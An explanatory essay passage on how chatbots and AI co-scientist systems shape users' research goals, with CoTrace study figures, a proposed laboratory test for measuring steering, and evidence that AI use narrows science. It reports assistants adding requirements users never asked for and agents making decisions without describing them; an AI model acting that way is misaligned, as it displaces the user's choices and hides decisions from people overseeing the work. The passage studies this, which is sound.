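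The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real chatbot conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did 11% to 26% of the goal shaping, depending on the task, and at least 96% of the work of carrying out the goals. They rarely set the overall aim but contributed much more to individual requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

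Even a requirement that a person wrote may have started with the model. Kim and colleagues looked at 30 requirements that users had introduced under the assistant's influence, and in 60% of them the user was reacting to a draft or other material from the assistant. Similarly, a scientist who reads ten hypotheses about one protein might add a preference about that protein without considering other proteins.

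Models had more influence when requests were vague. In simulations where language models played both user and assistant, the assistant normally introduced 31% of the requirements. When the simulated user could give loose hints instead of firm instructions, the share rose to 70%. In one session, the user suggested that two mathematical problems might be relevant to a literature review. The assistant added a requirement that the review be a single flowing narrative without subheadings, which the user had never asked for.

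The simulations also come close to measuring whether people get what they ask for. The final output met 63% of the requirements that users introduced and 75% of those that the assistant introduced. Much of this gap arose because the assistant often carried out its own requirements in the same message where it introduced them.

Agents that act on their own seemed to shape goals less than chatbots:

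| Task | Requirements introduced by chatbots | Requirements introduced by autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

This could be misleading, because the two sets of conversations came from different people and models, and an agent can make a decision without describing it. In a controlled simulation, requiring the assistant to send a message before using any tool raised its share of requirements from 25% to 43%. Some of that increase may come from decisions the agent would otherwise have made silently. A long Kosmos run could contain many such decisions.

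People may not notice how much a model has decided. Kim and colleagues had ten frequent AI users plan a trip with a language model, then rate each side's contribution before and after seeing the CoTrace analysis. Their average rating of their own contribution to carrying out the task fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Nine noticed something about the collaboration that they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but said "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

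The participants may have adjusted their ratings to match the numbers on the screen, the sample was only ten people planning trips, and none of the tasks involved generating hypotheses. But if people misjudge their role in planning a holiday, which they understand well, scientists' questionnaire answers about whether they felt in control of a 12-hour run would be weak evidence of how much they steered it.

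### A test a laboratory could run

A laboratory can measure steering more directly by repeating a goal, changing one criterion and comparing the results. The following is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Run the same goal three times without changing anything, and save each top-ten list.
2. Change one criterion and run the goal three more times. Alternate these with the unchanged runs, so that a software update can't affect only one group.
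3. Remove the labels and have a colleague decide which hypotheses are the same idea, for example because they share a drug and a mechanism.
4. Count how many ideas each pair of unchanged lists has in common, then how many each unchanged list shares with each changed one.
5. Have the colleague mark which hypotheses meet the new criterion, still without knowing which list they came from.

The unchanged runs show how much the list varies by itself, a question that PREreview's assessment also raises about the Virtual Lab.

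Suppose lists generated without changing the criterion share six of their ten hypotheses on average, and lists from before and after the change share five. Four of the ten hypotheses would have been new even without the change, so the criterion had little effect. Someone who saw only one list from each group might attribute all five new hypotheses to the criterion.

The overlap shows whether the list changed, and the colleague's marks show whether it changed in the right direction. With "testable in cell cultures within three months" as the new criterion, the invented results might look like this:

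| Shared by unchanged lists | Shared after the change | Meet the criterion before | Meet the criterion after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | The criterion had little effect |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | The criterion changed the list but not as intended |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 9 | The scientist steered the system |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 | The list already met the criterion |

The last case is easy to mistake for a failure. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers selected ideas from the same pool of 100 under two sets of criteria and expected some overlap, since a good idea can rank highly under both. A laboratory should therefore choose a criterion that most of its current top ten don't meet.

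That study also had participants rate a control idea on both occasions, to account for changes in their standards. A laboratory can mostly avoid such changes by having its colleague assess all six lists in one sitting.

Three runs of each kind are enough to detect a large effect. If the criterion made no difference, all three changed lists would contain more suitable hypotheses than any unchanged list only one time in 20. With four runs of each kind, this would happen one time in 70. Testing a criterion with an obvious effect, such as "only drugs that patients can take as tablets", is also worthwhile. If the list still doesn't change, the instruction is probably not reaching the relevant agents.

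If the software can re-rank an existing pool of hypotheses, the laboratory can repeat the test without generating new ones. A criterion that reorders the old pool but has no effect on a new run may be reaching only the judge and not the agents that write hypotheses. The scientist could then try adding that criterion to the goal.

### Whether the goal and the final choice are enough

Developers can reply that most of these measures count the wrong things. A lab head may write far fewer words than their students and still direct the research by choosing the problem, setting the budget and deciding which results to pursue. On this view, the scientist should make those decisions and hand over the rest. A system that needed approval for every detail would save no time, and one that followed the scientist's existing views too closely would have little to offer. Zou says that telling the agents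 exactly how to work would limit their creativity, and that he wants ideas he would not think of himself. OpenAI describes a similar division of work in its own research, with people setting priorities and choosing among results.

This argument is strong when the scientist has a precise question and the expertise to reject a bad answer. Penadés's group knew which puzzle about bacterial DNA it wanted to solve, and Co-Scientist's default criteria could not have turned that into a different project.

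Critics can answer that a scientist's final choice means less when the system has already narrowed the options. If a system generates 200 hypotheses and shows ten, and the scientist picks two, the system has rejected 190 and the scientist eight. The default criteria influenced both those 190 rejections and which hypotheses the system generated. DiscoveryAgent lets scientists replace a proposal with their own, but they can't ask for an idea that was ranked too low to be shown and that they have never thought of.

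The critics' point matters more when the goal is broad. A scientist who gives Robin only the name of a disease can still reject the result, but has chosen little else about the direction of the research.

When many laboratories use the same system, they could collectively test fewer ideas even if each scientist makes the final choice. Suppose 100 groups studying one disease all choose freely from the same ten hypotheses. Together they will test at most ten ideas, whereas they might have tested 40 if they had worked separately. None of the measures above would detect this, because each applies to one scientist using one system.

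The main evidence that AI narrows research comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). They analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025, and used a language model to identify about 311,000 that relied on AI methods. To measure the range of topics, they represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together, then compared how widely samples of AI papers and other papers were spread.

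The AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics. The narrowing appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI use was also associated with 22% less follow-on engagement between scientists. Individual researchers still had good reasons to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

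These results support the critics' concern but do not show that default criteria or shortlists cause the narrowing. Most of the papers used older methods, such as image-recognition networks, and the analysis of recent language models is preliminary. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in data-rich areas, which appears to be a major reason for the narrower range. Co-scientist systems could have a similar effect, since Kosmos needs a dataset and Co-Scientist depends on published literature, but the size of that effect cannot be inferred from this study.

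The developers' argument also assumes that people will continue to choose the questions. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it would work under human supervision. Fortune (2026) describes the target as a system that could set its own research questions. A scientist supervising such a system might still make the final choice but would no longer set the questions, which developers now treat as the most important decision.

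Developers could settle part of the dispute with records they may already have. They could check how often unconnected users with similar goals receive the same top-ranked hypotheses, and compare this with how often scientists working without the system propose the same ideas. They could then change a default, such as the emphasis on novelty, for a random half of the users who agree to take part. If the two halves tested very different hypotheses, the default would have a large effect on what those laboratories study.
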